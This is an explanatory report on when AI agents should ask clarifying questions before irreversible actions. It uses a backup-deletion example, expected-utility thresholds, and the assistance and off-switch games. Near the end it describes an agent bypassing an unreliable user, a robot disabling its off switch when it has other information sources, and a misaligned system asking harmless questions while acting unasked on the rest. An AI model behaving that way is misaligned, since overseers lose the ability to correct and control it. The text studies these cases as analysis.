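# Clarifying questions before AI systems act: what they achieve and where they fall short for high-stakes instructions

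## What a clarifying dialogue is and what it must get right

A clarifying dialogue is an exchange in which an AI system, unsure what a person wants, asks before it acts. It is most useful for agents, which are AI systems that can use tools to do things such as run commands or send messages. If a chatbot misreads a request, it gives an unhelpful answer and the person can try again, but an agent may already have changed something by then.

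Suppose a user tells an agent to "delete the old backups". The server holds a year of nightly copies, a few recent ones, and a folder from a machine the company has retired. The agent is 90% sure that the user means last year's nightly copies. It could delete them, ask, or leave everything alone. If it deletes the wrong files, there may be no other copy.

The user's intent is what they want done, including limits they did not state, such as keeping the tax records. Scope is the set of objects and operations that the user has authorised the agent to touch. Blast radius is how far the consequences of an action reach and how hard they are to undo. An instruction is high-stakes if misreading it could cause large or irreversible harm, so the four words about backups qualify even though they sound routine. There is usually also an operator, who deploys the system, sets the rules it works under,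 and may have forbidden deletions that the user would allow.

### From direct manipulation to mixed initiative

In a mixed-initiative arrangement, either the person or the system may take the next step, including asking a question. Jiang and Arkin (2015), in *Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Interaction*, trace the term to a 1970 paper by Carbonell on a teaching program that held a dialogue with students, and report that researchers had still not agreed on a definition.

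The idea gained ground in the 1990s, when interface designers disagreed over how much a computer should do unprompted. *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997), a magazine article, contains excerpts from debates at two conferences between Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland and Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory. Shneiderman argued for direct manipulation, a term he coined in 1982 for interfaces in which users point at what they want, act in small reversible steps and see the result at once. He held that people who control each step are willing to take responsibility for what happens. Maes replied that the web had grown too large and changeable for this, that most users had no training, and that people with too much to keep track of end up delegating. One of her group's agents sold second-hand goods. The owner of a U2 album could tell it to ask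 $12, to go no lower than $9, and to hold out until near the end of two months.

That instruction includes a price, a floor and a deadline. "Delete the old backups" includes nothing comparable, and Shneiderman told an anecdote about what can happen when such details are missing. Someone had photographed one of the debates with an autofocus camera, and most of the pictures were blurred because the camera had focused on the poster behind the speakers. He concluded that agents don't always do what people expect. The camera also had no way to ask whether the speakers or the poster was the subject.

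Maes and Shneiderman disagreed less than the title of their debate suggests. Maes called the two approaches complementary and wanted users to be able to hand over tasks without ever feeling out of control, a principle Shneiderman said he could have written himself. But direct manipulation was safe partly because actions were reversible, and a user who can undo a step hardly needs a question before it. That protection doesn't cover deleting the only copy of a file, whether a person or an agent does it.

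Mixed initiative offered a middle way between the two camps. Marti Hearst, introducing a 1999 set of essays by Allen, Horvitz and colleagues titled *Mixed-Initiative Interaction*, described it as a flexible strategy in which person and computer each contribute what they do best at the most appropriate time. James Allen of the University of Rochester classified the types of mixed-initiative dialogue. *Mixed-Initiative Interaction = Mixed Computation* (Ramakrishnan, Capra and Pérez-Quiñones, 2002) illustrates levels of this kind with an automated pizza line. At the simplest level, one party volunteers information out of turn, as when the system asks what size of pizza the caller wants and the caller says "sausage". At another, the system breaks off to clarify something it has not understood. At the most sophisticated level, the parties negotiate over who should lead. The agent with the backups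 needs only the clarifying subdialogue, in which it takes the lead to ask a question and gives it back once the question is answered.

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a working assistant for Microsoft's Outlook email program. When a user opened a message, a text classifier estimated the probability that the user would want to see the calendar or make an appointment. The classifier was trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. At low probabilities LookOut did nothing, in the middle range it asked the user, and at high probabilities it drafted the appointment itself. The cut-offs came from weighing the benefits and drawbacks of each outcome.

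If the user ignored its question, LookOut apologised and withdrew after a while, waiting longer when the estimated probability was higher. It also followed Horvitz's principle that an uncertain system should do less, but do it correctly. If a message gave no clear day or time, LookOut opened a view of the whole week instead of guessing an hour.

Horvitz reported a design and a study of timing but did not test whether users ended up with better calendars. Guessing carried little risk for LookOut because it showed the user a draft to edit before saving, so a bad guess wasted a few seconds and caused some irritation. The agent with the backups has the same three options, but a wrong guess may destroy data that nobody can restore.

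### Understood well enough for the purpose

Psychologists were studying how people manage the same problem with one another. Clark and Schaefer (1989), in *Contributing to Discourse*, used a large collection of British conversations recorded without the speakers' knowledge. In their account, one person presents an utterance, and the other accepts it by giving evidence of having understood. They continue until both believe that the listener has understood "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes", a process called grounding.

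Listeners give five grades of evidence that they have understood, from weakest to strongest: continuing to pay attention, moving on to a relevant next step, acknowledging with something like "uh huh", demonstrating understanding (for example, by paraphrasing), and repeating what was said word for word. A listener who is stuck opens a side sequence, a short exchange that finishes before the main conversation continues. In one recording, someone asks what to do about "this boy", and the listener checks the name ("Duveen?") and hears a murmur of assent before answering. A clarifying question from an AI system has the same structure.

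How much evidence of understanding people want depends on what they are doing. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, cite calls to directory enquiries in which customers repeated the number back over 70% of the time, which few people would do with gossip. They add that a faulty utterance matters more when it leads to a more serious failure. Brennan's *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers* gives the example of a man arranging to meet a friend, who will want strong evidence that the friend has understood if he really hates being stood up in public. By the same reasoning, an agent should get more evidence that it has understood an instruction before deleting backups than before listing them.

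Grounding theory also explains why silence is a poor safeguard. Clark and Brennan stress that people look for positive signs of understanding, not just an absence of complaints. In conversation, the most common sign is that the listener goes on to reply, which works because the first speaker can still object. In the British recordings, one speaker asks who "evaluates" a property, is told that the surveyor does, and explains that the question was about who sets the asking price. Clearing up the misunderstanding took a couple of turns. An agent told to "delete the old backups" gives the same kind of evidence when it deletes them, but by the time the user can say "no, I meant the others", the files are gone.

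In *Reflections on Challenges and Promises of Mixed-Initiative Interaction* (2007), Horvitz used the 1977 Tenerife aviation disaster, which killed 583 people, as an extreme case. Horvitz called it a catastrophic breakdown of mutual understanding, and imagined a system that would follow conversations between pilots and air-traffic controllers and raise an alert, or delay the next step, when their beliefs diverged.

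Human conversation is an imperfect guide to designing clarifying dialogues. Shneiderman denied that it is a good model for user interfaces, and Clark and Brennan show that the medium changes how much effort grounding takes. An agent that receives a typed command can't see the user point or nod, or hear them hesitate, as a person in the same room could.

### Ambiguous, underspecified and mistaken instructions

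An ambiguous instruction can be read in two or more ways. Clark and Brennan quote a Marx Brothers exchange in which Groucho wants Chico to meet Mr. Jones, and Chico asks where. In the backup example, "old" could describe the backups or, loosely, the machine they came from. Context often shows which reading is meant. If the user has spent the morning complaining that nightly copies are filling the disk, they are unlikely to mean the retired machine, and there is little need to ask.

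An instruction is underspecified when it and its context do not determine which action, target or scope the person wants. This can happen because context leaves an ambiguity unresolved, but it can also happen when no word has a second meaning. Suppose a user asks an agent to delete old copies, and "old" clearly refers to their age. The agent still does not know whether old means thirty days or a year, or whether to keep the last copy from each month. The user may not have decided either, in which case they have to decide in order to answer the agent's question.

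The remaining kind of instruction is clear but mistaken. Suppose a user says "Delete the folder from the retired machine", believing that a second copy exists when none does. The agent can follow the instruction exactly and destroy data the user wanted to keep. Asking "which folder do you mean?" would only get the same answer again. It would help more to tell the user that this is the last copy. Clark and Brennan give a small example of such a repair. A speaker mentions "a man called Annegra" in a questioning tone, which invites correction, and the listener, who knows the man, supplies the right name, Allegra. A confident typed command has no such cue, and the agent can hardly tell a user who has named the wrong folder from one who has named the right one.

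A specification gap is any difference between what someone states in an instruction or goal and what they would want in the case at hand. The goals that designers give a system can also have such gaps, and the stakes there may be even higher.

### Clarifying questions and approval requests

A clarifying question asks what the user wants when the instruction leaves it open. An agent asked to delete old backups might ask, "Do you want to remove only last year's nightly copies, or the retired machine's folder as well?" An approval request, such as "Delete 365 files?", asks for a yes or no to an action the agent has already chosen. The user has to think about which files should go to answer the first question, but can approve the deletion without knowing which files the agent picked. A user who has a different set in mind will then approve a misreading.

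Engineers have long treated offering options and seeking approval as separate steps. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) revisits the levels of automation that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up in 1978 after a study of underwater robots. At level 2 of 10, the computer offers a complete set of alternatives. At level 3 it narrows them to a few, at level 4 it suggests one, and at level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the human approves. Johnson and colleagues doubt that these levels run in order from less machine control to more. Whoever gathers the options can filter them, and the person choosing may have no other way to learn what is missing. The same objection applies to clarifying questions. If the agent offers two folders and the user wanted a third, the agent has already excluded the user's choice before asking.

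Some approval requests, however, partly serve as clarifying questions. The pizza line of Ramakrishnan and colleagues ends by reading back the size, topping and crust and asking whether that is correct. The caller need only say yes, but first hears the system's whole interpretation and can catch an error in it. An agent that lists the folders it will delete, their dates and what will remain gives the user the same chance. LookOut's offer to make an appointment is a borderline case, because the system has already picked the action but asks because it is uncertain whether the user wants it.

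### Five conditions

A clarifying dialogue prevents the harm of misreading a high-stakes instruction only if five conditions hold. Each can fail on its own in the backup example.

1. The system notices the gap. An agent that treats 90% as certainty deletes the files without a word.
2. It asks a question that bears on the gap. If it asks whether to send a report afterwards, it gets an answer and is no wiser about which files to delete.
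3. It gets a correct answer from someone entitled to give it. The user may misremember what the retired machine held, or the folder may belong to another department.
4. The user still checks the result. Someone who has just answered a sensible question may wave through the file list that follows.
5. The system acts within the answer. "Only last year's nightly copies" does not authorise a clean-up command that removes the directory above them as well.

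Suppose, for illustration, that each of the five conditions held nine times in ten and that the failures were independent. All five would then hold 0.9⁵ of the time, or 59%. Independence is doubtful, since a user in a hurry is likely both to answer carelessly and to skip the check. Without independence, the joint figure could be as high as 90%, if the failures always happened together, or as low as 50%, if no two ever did. A failed condition also doesn't always mean lost data. If the agent's 90% is accurate, it will usually delete the right files even when it never notices the gap, but that success comes from a good guess rather than the dialogue.

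## When asking is worth more than acting

An agent that is right nine times in ten about what to delete may still do better to ask first, even though most of its questions will turn out to be unnecessary. That depends on how much damage a wrong deletion would do, how much a question would bother the user, and whether it matters if nothing gets deleted today. Horvitz showed how to weigh these using expected utility, the average value of an option's possible outcomes, weighted by their probability.

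### Deriving the threshold

Let G be the goal that the agent suspects the user has, here the deletion of last year's nightly copies. Let p be the probability that the user has that goal, given evidence such as the wording of the command. The agent can act (A), ask (D, for dialogue) or do nothing (N). Under each option the user may or may not have the goal, so there are six outcomes, each of which must be assigned a utility. For example, u(A, not G) is the value of deleting the nightly copies when the user meant something else.

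The three expected utilities are:

EU(A) = p · u(A, G) + (1 − p) · u(A, not G)

EU(D) = p · u(D, G) + (1 − p) · u(D, not G)

EU(N) = p · u(N, G) + (1 − p) · u(N, not G)

On a graph with p along the bottom, each of these is a straight line, and the agent should choose whichever line is highest at its own value of p. The choice changes where two lines cross. To find a crossing point, Horvitz's method is to set two expected utilities equal and solve for p. Setting EU(A) equal to EU(D) and collecting terms gives:

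p · [u(A, G) − u(D, G)] = (1 − p) · [u(D, not G) − u(A, not G)]

The bracket on the left is what a question wastes if the agent's guess was right. The bracket on the right is what a question saves if the guess was wrong. Solving for p gives the threshold between asking and acting:

p* = [u(D, not G) − u(A, not G)] / ([u(D, not G) − u(A, not G)] + [u(A, G) − u(D, G)])

The agent does better to act above p* and to ask below it. This assumes both brackets are positive, which Horvitz regarded as the typical case. That assumption can fail when a wrong guess is as trivial as one of LookOut's, because a question may then annoy the user more than the mistake would.

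Setting EU(N) equal to EU(D) in the same way gives the threshold between doing nothing and asking. Both formulas depend only on differences between utilities, so the choice of units doesn't matter.

### The backup example in numbers

Suppose that deleting the right files is worth 10 to the user, deleting the wrong ones −50, and doing nothing 0. Asking first subtracts 1. If the agent's guess is right, the user says yes and the agent deletes the files, for a total of 9. If the guess is wrong, the user says no and nothing happens, for a total of −1. If p is the probability that the guess is right, the expected utility of deleting without asking is 10p − 50(1 − p), and that of asking is 9p − (1 − p), or 10p − 1.

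At p = 0.9, deleting is worth 4 and asking is worth 8. The agent should ask whenever p is between 0.10 and 0.98, where the upper threshold is 49 / (49 + 1). Below 0.10 it should do nothing, and above 0.98 it should delete without asking. If it could not ask, it should delete whenever p is above 0.83, which includes 0.9.

| Probability that the guess is right | Delete, if a mistake costs 50 | Delete, if a mistake costs 5,000 | Ask | Do nothing |
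|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −47 | −4,749.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 0.50 | −20 | −2,495 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 4 | −491 | 8 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 9.4 | −40.1 | 8.9 | 0 |

The 0.98 threshold also follows from a simpler comparison. The user gets the benefit of a correct deletion whether or not the agent asks first, so that benefit cancels out. That leaves a certain loss of 1 from asking against a possible loss of 50 from deleting the wrong files, so acting is better only if the chance of a mistake is below 1 in 50. If the files are irreplaceable and a wrong deletion means a loss of 5,000, the chance of a mistake must be below 1 in 5,000, which raises the threshold to 0.9998.

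The lower threshold stays at 0.10 because it compares asking with doing nothing, and neither deletes the wrong files. Derner (2026) finds the same pattern in *CATWAY* for robots that must carry out, ask about or refuse an instruction. Derner assigns a loss of 20 to carrying out an unsafe instruction and 2 to asking about one, and a loss of 1 to asking about a clear instruction and 4 to refusing one. If the only doubt is whether an instruction is clear or unsafe, the robot should carry it out when the probability that it is clear exceeds 18/19 (about 0.95), refuse when that probability is below 0.4, and ask in between. Increasing the loss for carrying out an unsafe instruction raises the upper threshold but doesn't change the lower one, so the robot asks more often and refuses no more than before.

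These figures are for a yes-or-no question. A question that also brings out what the user did want is worth more, because the agent can then delete the right files even if its guess was wrong. Latif, Sandu and colleagues (2026) derive the threshold for acting without asking in that case in *Great Listeners, Poor Decision-Makers*, a paper on voice assistants. The threshold is 1 − C/(G + L), where C is the cost of the question, G is the gain from a right action and L is the cost of a wrong one. In their example, G is 1 and C is 0.3, so the assistant needs a probability of 0.85 for a reversible action whose failure costs 1, and 0.97 for an irreversible one whose failure costs 10. For the backups, the threshold is 1 − 1/60, or 0.983, which is close to the earlier 0.98. The lower threshold disappears, however, because asking is now worth 9 however unlikely the agent's guess is to be right.

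LookOut let users set either the utilities or the two thresholds directly. Horvitz pointed out that a threshold chosen directly still implies a set of utilities. An operator who tells the agent to delete whenever it is 95% sure is treating a wrong deletion as 20 times as bad as asking a yes-or-no question. If the operator applies the same 95% to every command, a mistaken deletion is treated as no worse than a mistaken file listing.

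### Expected regret and the value of knowing

*Act or Clarify?* (Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues, 2026) frames the choice in terms of regret. The regret of an action is how much better the best action would have done, given what turned out to be true. Expected regret is its average over the possibilities. If a mistaken deletion again loses 50, deleting at p = 0.9 leads to regret only when the guess is wrong, so its expected regret is 0.1 × 50 = 5. Doing nothing misses a gain of 10 when the guess is right, so its expected regret is 0.9 × 10 = 9, which makes deleting the better choice.

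Its expected regret of 5 is also the expected value of perfect information, the average gain from learning the truth before choosing. An agent that knew the truth would delete in nine cases out of ten and do nothing in the tenth, averaging 9 instead of 4. Subtracting 1 for asking the question leaves a gain of 4, which is the gap between asking and acting in the table. The thresholds of 0.10 and 0.98 are the two points where the value of knowing the truth equals the 1 subtracted for asking.

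Perfect information is worth the most, 8.33, when p is 0.83, the point at which deleting and doing nothing are equally good. The agent is most uncertain at p = 0.5, but perfect information is worth only 5 there, the same as at p = 0.9. If asking a question reduced the payoff by more than 8.33, it would not be worthwhile at any p.

The value of a question also stops rising once the stakes are high enough. At p = 0.9, if the loss from a mistake exceeds 90, an agent that can't ask should do nothing, which forgoes an average gain of 9. Even when a wrong deletion would lose 5,000, perfect information is therefore worth 9, not the 500 that acting on a guess would lose on average. High stakes are a strong reason not to act on a guess, but they justify asking only if the user would benefit from having the job done.

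An agent can be very uncertain about what a request means and still risk no regret by acting. Suppose the agent can't tell whether "old" means older than thirty days or older than sixty, but the server holds no copies between those ages. Both readings select the same files, so the agent has no need to ask. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) use this test in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*: a system should act if some action is acceptable under every reading the request allows. The models they evaluated often intervened even when such an action existed.

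The value of perfect information is an upper limit on what a question is worth, since a real question may settle only part of the doubt. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, calculate what a particular question is worth when there are many possible intents. A language model assigns a probability to each intent, predicts how the user might answer each candidate question, and revises the probabilities for each answer. For each question, the method then estimates how much an answer would raise the expected utility of the best action, and subtracts a penalty for asking. The system asks the highest-scoring question if its score is positive, and otherwise acts.

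Dong and colleagues tested this method on four tasks, including a guessing game that awarded 1 point for identifying the right animal out of 100 and 10 points for identifying the right disease out of 15. They report that the method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. It did less well when the penalty for each question was high. In the guessing game with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, it led by 1.36 points when the penalty was 0.05. When the penalty was 0.20, it still asked questions that weren't worth the lost points and scored −0.96, while an agent that never asked scored 0.

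### When people ask

Tsvilodub and colleagues also ran two experiments on whether people's questions follow this logic. In the first, 125 English speakers each read four short scenes, such as one in which a bar customer asks what drinks there are. The menu had two kinds of drink, with either two or four of each. The customer was either equally likely to want each kind or almost certain to want one of them. The bartender could list everything, list only one kind, or ask what the customer was after. The drawback of answering without asking was the effort of reciting a long list.

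With the long menu, participants asked the question more often when the customer's preference was uncertain (a coefficient of 1.58 on the log-odds scale, with a 95% credible interval from 0.75 to 2.48). With the short menu, uncertainty made no credible difference to how often they asked (−0.21, from −0.99 to 0.58), but it made them more likely to list everything. This fits the regret calculation, because a bartender with four drinks to name can suit every customer with a short list and so has little to gain from asking.

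Tsvilodub and colleagues then fitted a model in which the probability of asking rises with the expected regret of the best available answer. On a scale where a perfectly suited answer is worth 1, the fitted regret was 0.32 for the long menu with an uncertain customer and no more than 0.17 in the other three conditions. The model's tipping point was 0.18. Versions without either uncertainty or cost fitted worse. The full model still did not capture part of the pattern, because participants who listed only one kind of drink tended to pick the kind the scene had mentioned last.

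The second experiment more closely resembles an agent being given a command. Its 120 participants, two of whom the researchers excluded, imagined receiving an instruction such as "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" in a kitchen with one, two or three closed cabinets. They rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to take each of several actions, including opening a particular cabinet and asking which one held the pots. In other scenes, the instruction left unclear how or by when to do something. Some mistakes were minor, like opening the wrong cabinet, and others were serious, like breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer.

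Ratings of asking were 19.90 points higher (14.79 to 24.91) with some uncertainty than with none. More uncertainty raised them by only another 0.03 points (−4.99 to 5.23), but ratings of acting directly fell at both steps, first by 25.85 points and then by another 7.93. When errors had worse consequences, ratings of asking rose by 4.47 points (0.38 to 8.48) and ratings of acting fell by 6.60.

A threshold rule would produce this levelling-off, because a guess is right half the time with two cabinets and a third of the time with three, and asking can easily be the best choice in both cases. The small effect of the stakes is harder to reconcile with the rule. Opening the wrong cabinet is about as much trouble as asking, while breaking down the wrong door is far more, so one would expect a large difference. Uncertainty should also matter more when mistakes are worse, yet it raised ratings of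 asking by 21.21 points in the high-stakes scenes and 18.60 in the low-stakes ones, and the intervals around those figures overlap heavily. The effect may have been muted because people were rating imagined actions and nobody had to pay for a door. The experiment shows that people take both uncertainty and the stakes into account, but not that they weigh them according to the formula.

### Probabilities, losses and answers

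The rule needs a calibrated probability, meaning that the agent is right in 90% of the cases where it is 90% sure. Vatsa and Eiers (2026), in *Bellman Language Models*, prove that a wrong estimate does no harm unless a threshold lies between the estimate and the true probability. Their example is a system that handles failed software tests at Mozilla by dismissing the failure, passing it to a person or undoing the code change, with thresholds at 0.125 and 0.75. Estimating 0.3 instead of 0.5 doesn't affect the system's choice, but estimating 0.8 instead of 0.7 makes it undo a change that a person should have looked at. Likewise, the agent with the backups should ask both when p is 0.7 and when it is 0.9. If it estimates 0.99 when p is 0.9, it deletes without asking, and the expected result is 4 instead of the 8 it would get by asking.

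Calibration becomes much harder to establish as the stakes rise. By a standard rule of thumb, which Vatsa and Eiers use for another purpose, if an agent makes no errors in n cases, we can be 95% confident that its error rate is below 3/n. An agent would therefore need 150 error-free cases to justify acting at a threshold of 0.98. At 0.9998 it would need 15,000, all similar to the current case. Few operators will have that many for irreversible deletions, so in practice an agent with a threshold this high has to ask, however sure it claims to be.

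The confidence that models report can also be too coarse for deciding whether to act. Derner asked small language models to classify each instruction ten times and counted the votes. All ten votes agreed for 74% to 98% of the calibration instructions, depending on the model and its settings. Whether the robot acted then depended mostly on how much doubt the system allowed for after a unanimous vote. In two of the six configurations, the fitted allowance was so large that a robot relying on votes alone never carried out a clear instruction. Derner fixed this by adding the model's separate ratings of ambiguity, infeasibility and risk.

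The probability p has to cover everything that must be right. Latif and colleagues point out that a voice assistant must be right that someone was speaking to it, that the speaker had the authority to give the command, and that it heard the words correctly. If each of these is 95% likely and they are independent, p is only about 0.86. An agent deleting backups must also be right about several things, including the machine, the cut-off date and the user's authority to delete the files.

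Someone also has to decide how large each loss is. Tsvilodub and colleagues did not extend their model to the second experiment, partly because they saw no obvious common scale for wasted time and a broken door. Derner treats the numbers in the loss table as a statement of the operator's preferences, not as estimates. That seems right for the backups too, since the agent can't know how much the tax records matter to the user. A rough figure is often enough. At p = 0.9, for example, the agent should ask first if the loss from a mistake is 50, and also if it is 5,000.

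The burden of a question also varies. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that send questions to the same busy person. One agent's question may delay another's, and an agent can first search for the answer itself, for instance in old records. An agent with other work to do may do better to ask early, because it can keep working while it waits for a reply. In 864 simulated cases, a policy that coordinated the agents' questions cut total costs by an average of 18% to 31% compared with three common rules for when to ask.

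Some limits, such as an operator's ban on deletions, should not be weighed against benefits, because a large enough benefit to the user would outweigh any finite penalty for breaking them. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) extends Horvitz's comparison to language-model agents but treats permission separately. It rules out external actions whenever authorisation is unknown, though the agent may still ask for it. The comparison also covers only one decision at a time. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that in a longer task, two steps with the same risk of failure may not call for the same intervention, since an email to the wrong person may be impossible to take back.

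The value of asking in the table, 10p − 1, holds only if the user answers correctly. If the user approves the wrong files, they are still lost, and asking has added 1 to the loss.

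## Why uncertainty about goals is a reason to ask

The calculations for the backups assumed that the agent counts the user's losses as its own and accepts that it may have misread the command. AI designers have traditionally made neither assumption. They give a system a numerical objective, which it treats as a complete account of what people want, so it has no reason to ask them. Since 2016, researchers based mainly at the University of California, Berkeley, have argued for systems that are unsure of their objective. They argue that such a system does better by consulting people and letting them stop it.

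### A payoff that only the person knows

The central model for this argument is the assistance game, which *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines as a game between a human and a robot. The robot can stand for any AI system. Both players receive the same payoff, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where s is the state of the world, a_H and a_R are the human's and the robot's actions, and θ describes what the human wants. The human knows θ from the start, while the robot has only a probability distribution over its possible values. On each turn, both players see the state, choose an action and see what the other did. Each tries to maximize the total payoff.

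In inverse reinforcement learning, a machine watches someone's behaviour and infers the reward behind it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found two flaws in using that method alone. A robot that adopts a coffee drinker's reward will try to get coffee for itself, and a person who makes coffee efficiently, as if nobody were watching, teaches the robot little. In an assistance game, the robot's goal is for the person to have coffee, so both gain if the person explains the steps and the robot asks what the button with the steam symbol on the coffee machine does. Teaching and asking therefore need no separate reward.

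Their example of making office supplies shows the value of communication. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple 1 − θ. The human makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.51, and the robot initially treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. A human who ignores what the robot will infer makes two paperclips. The robot then infers only that θ is above 0.5, with an average of 0.75, and makes 90 paperclips, which are worth 45.9 to this human. If the human instead makes one of each, losing 0.02 in value, the robot infers that the human values them about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. Telling the robot this directly would also work.

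Watching the user can also leave a doubt that a question would settle. Suppose the user deletes one nightly copy by hand. They may want to clear only the nightly copies, or they may also want to clear the retired machine's folder and be equally likely to start with either. If the two goals were equally likely beforehand, the first now has a probability of two-thirds. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves more generally that if every action that is best for one goal is also best for another, seeing such an action cannot make the robot certain of the first goal, even if the human never makes mistakes.

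There is some evidence that AI systems can learn to ask questions in assistance games without being programmed to. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) cites work by Woodward and colleagues, whose neural networks developed ways of seeking information and answering questions when trained on such a game.

### What deferring is worth

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applies the same idea to a robot that a human can switch off. The robot is considering an action worth U to the human and has three options. It can act at once, for a payoff of U; switch itself off, for a payoff of 0; or announce the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

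The robot doesn't know U, but the human does and allows the action only if U is at least 0. Waiting therefore pays max(U, 0), the larger of U and 0. Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is never less than U and never less than 0, so the same holds for the averages:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The right-hand side is the best the robot can do without the human. The difference between the two sides, which the paper calls Δ, is the robot's incentive to defer:

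Δ = min{E[U | U > 0] · P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] · P(U < 0)}

The first term is the average benefit the robot would give up by switching itself off, and the second is the average harm it would risk by acting at once. Δ is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

For the backups, U is 10 with probability 0.9 and −50 with probability 0.1. Waiting is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9, and deleting at once is worth 4. The difference of 5 is the incentive to defer, which equals the expected value of perfect information. Subtracting 1 from the value of waiting, for the interruption, gives the earlier comparison of 8 with 4.

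The arithmetic is the same as Horvitz's, but here it shows that a robot with this kind of uncertainty has its own incentive to leave its off switch working. That incentive depends on how well the human's decisions reflect U. If the user approved nine requests in ten at random, waiting for approval would be worth 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, less than the 4 expected from acting immediately, so the agent would do better to bypass the user.

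The robot's announcement is what this report calls an approval request. A clarifying question that identified the right files would be worth 10 rather than 9, before subtracting the burden of asking.

### Why stated goals have gaps

A system should doubt its objective only if what people tell it is incomplete. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of Alice, an engineer who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She expects it to meet only dirt and grass, so she writes a reward that covers those. The robot then comes across lava. Alice's reward gives lava an arbitrary value, so a robot that takes the reward literally may drive into it.

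Their remedy is to treat the stated reward as evidence about the true one. They assume that a designer is more likely to choose a reward if it leads to good behaviour in the setting the designer had in mind:

P(stated reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true value of the resulting behaviour in that setting)

The number β measures how well the designer writes rewards. The robot uses Bayes' rule to infer the possible true rewards from the stated one. Alice's training map had no lava, so a reward that penalised lava and one that favoured it would have led to the same behaviour there. Her choice of reward is therefore no evidence of whether she wants the robot to avoid lava.

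The same reasoning applies to an operator who writes the rule "delete any backup older than thirty days" for a server that holds only nightly copies. Someone later moves the retired machine's folder onto that server. The rule covers the folder, but the operator would have written the same rule whether or not they wanted such folders kept.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on simulated maps. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and 5% of the test map was lava. In the harder versions, the robot had no lava detector, only 50 numerical readings for each square. It sampled possible true rewards and planned its path for the worst of them. It ran into lava less often than a robot that took the reward literally. Both did worse when Alice based her reward on a terrain classifier, which could mistake lava for the target.

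The robot in these tests never asked Alice anything and avoided whatever it didn't know. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that it would also have avoided an unexpected pot of gold. Similarly, an agent that left every unfamiliar folder alone would destroy nothing but might leave the disk full. They expected follow-up queries to the designer to be the key to handling misspecified objectives.

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) argues that designers can't avoid such gaps by being more careful. A complete contract would specify a reward for every action in every state of the world. Economists and legal scholars have long accepted that people can rarely write one, because nobody can foresee everything, drafting terms for remote possibilities takes more effort than it saves, and courts can't verify some of the facts that matter. Even a simple order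 for peas leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop. Reward designers likewise overlook circumstances, save effort, and want some things that no known method can teach a machine. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) extends the argument to language models, for which a complete contract would need a correct score for every possible response to every possible input.

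Contracts also show that an agent can fill many gaps in its instructions without asking. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine paying a worker for each box moved across a room. If a vase is in the way, the worker walks around it, because law and custom add an implied term about breakages. A robot rewarded the same way ignores the vase. They want AI systems to be able to draw on the same norms, which vary with the situation. For example, a broken vase matters little if the boxes contain urgently needed medical equipment. Custom likewise rules out deleting the operating system to free up disk space. Asking is useful when custom doesn't settle the matter, such as whether "old" files are those older than thirty days or a year.

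### The argument and its premises

Put together, these results support an argument with five premises:

1. What a person states is incomplete evidence of what they want.
2. The system's objective is to get the person what they want, even where that differs from what they stated.
3. The goals the system considers possible include the person's real one, or something close to it.
4. The person knows something about that goal that the system doesn't, and their reply reflects it.
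5. The reply is worth more than the trouble of getting it, and the system has no better source.

If all five are true, the system does better to ask before it acts. The work on reward design and contracts strongly supports the first, but the others are easier to dispute.

Developers have mostly not trained language models to pursue user goals that are hidden from the models. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) point out that reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method, trains a model to produce single responses that people rate highly, which discourages it from asking questions. They propose training language models on assistance games instead, with one model playing a user who has a hidden task and another judging whether the assistant completed it. This would reward useful questions, but it would not guarantee that the model had adopted the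 user's goal, because training only shapes behaviour on the cases it includes, and a model could learn to ask simply because asking scored well.

The questions a system asks are also weak evidence of its goals. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that willingness to seek human input might distinguish a well-aligned system from a badly aligned one, which has more to lose from being overruled. They add that counting questions would not be enough, because a badly aligned system could ask about harmless matters and act on the rest without asking.

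Another objection is that people often don't know what they want. Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, studied a robot helping someone who learns their own preferences by trying things. In simulations, the robot helped most of these learners if it had a correct model of how they learned. If it assumed that they already knew their preferences and made only occasional slips, they could end up worse off than with no robot. People's uncertainty about their own preferences therefore limits what a single answer can settle, even when they make no mistake in answering. But a question can still help when the person knows only some of their preferences. A user who has never thought about how many monthly copies to keep may know at once that the tax records must stay.

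The off-switch model also assumes that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information. Its designers acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs elsewhere and decide for itself. Consulting other sources can be harmless, as when an agent reads old records before bothering the user, but disabling the switch is not harmless, and the theorem does not rule it out when the robot has such sources.

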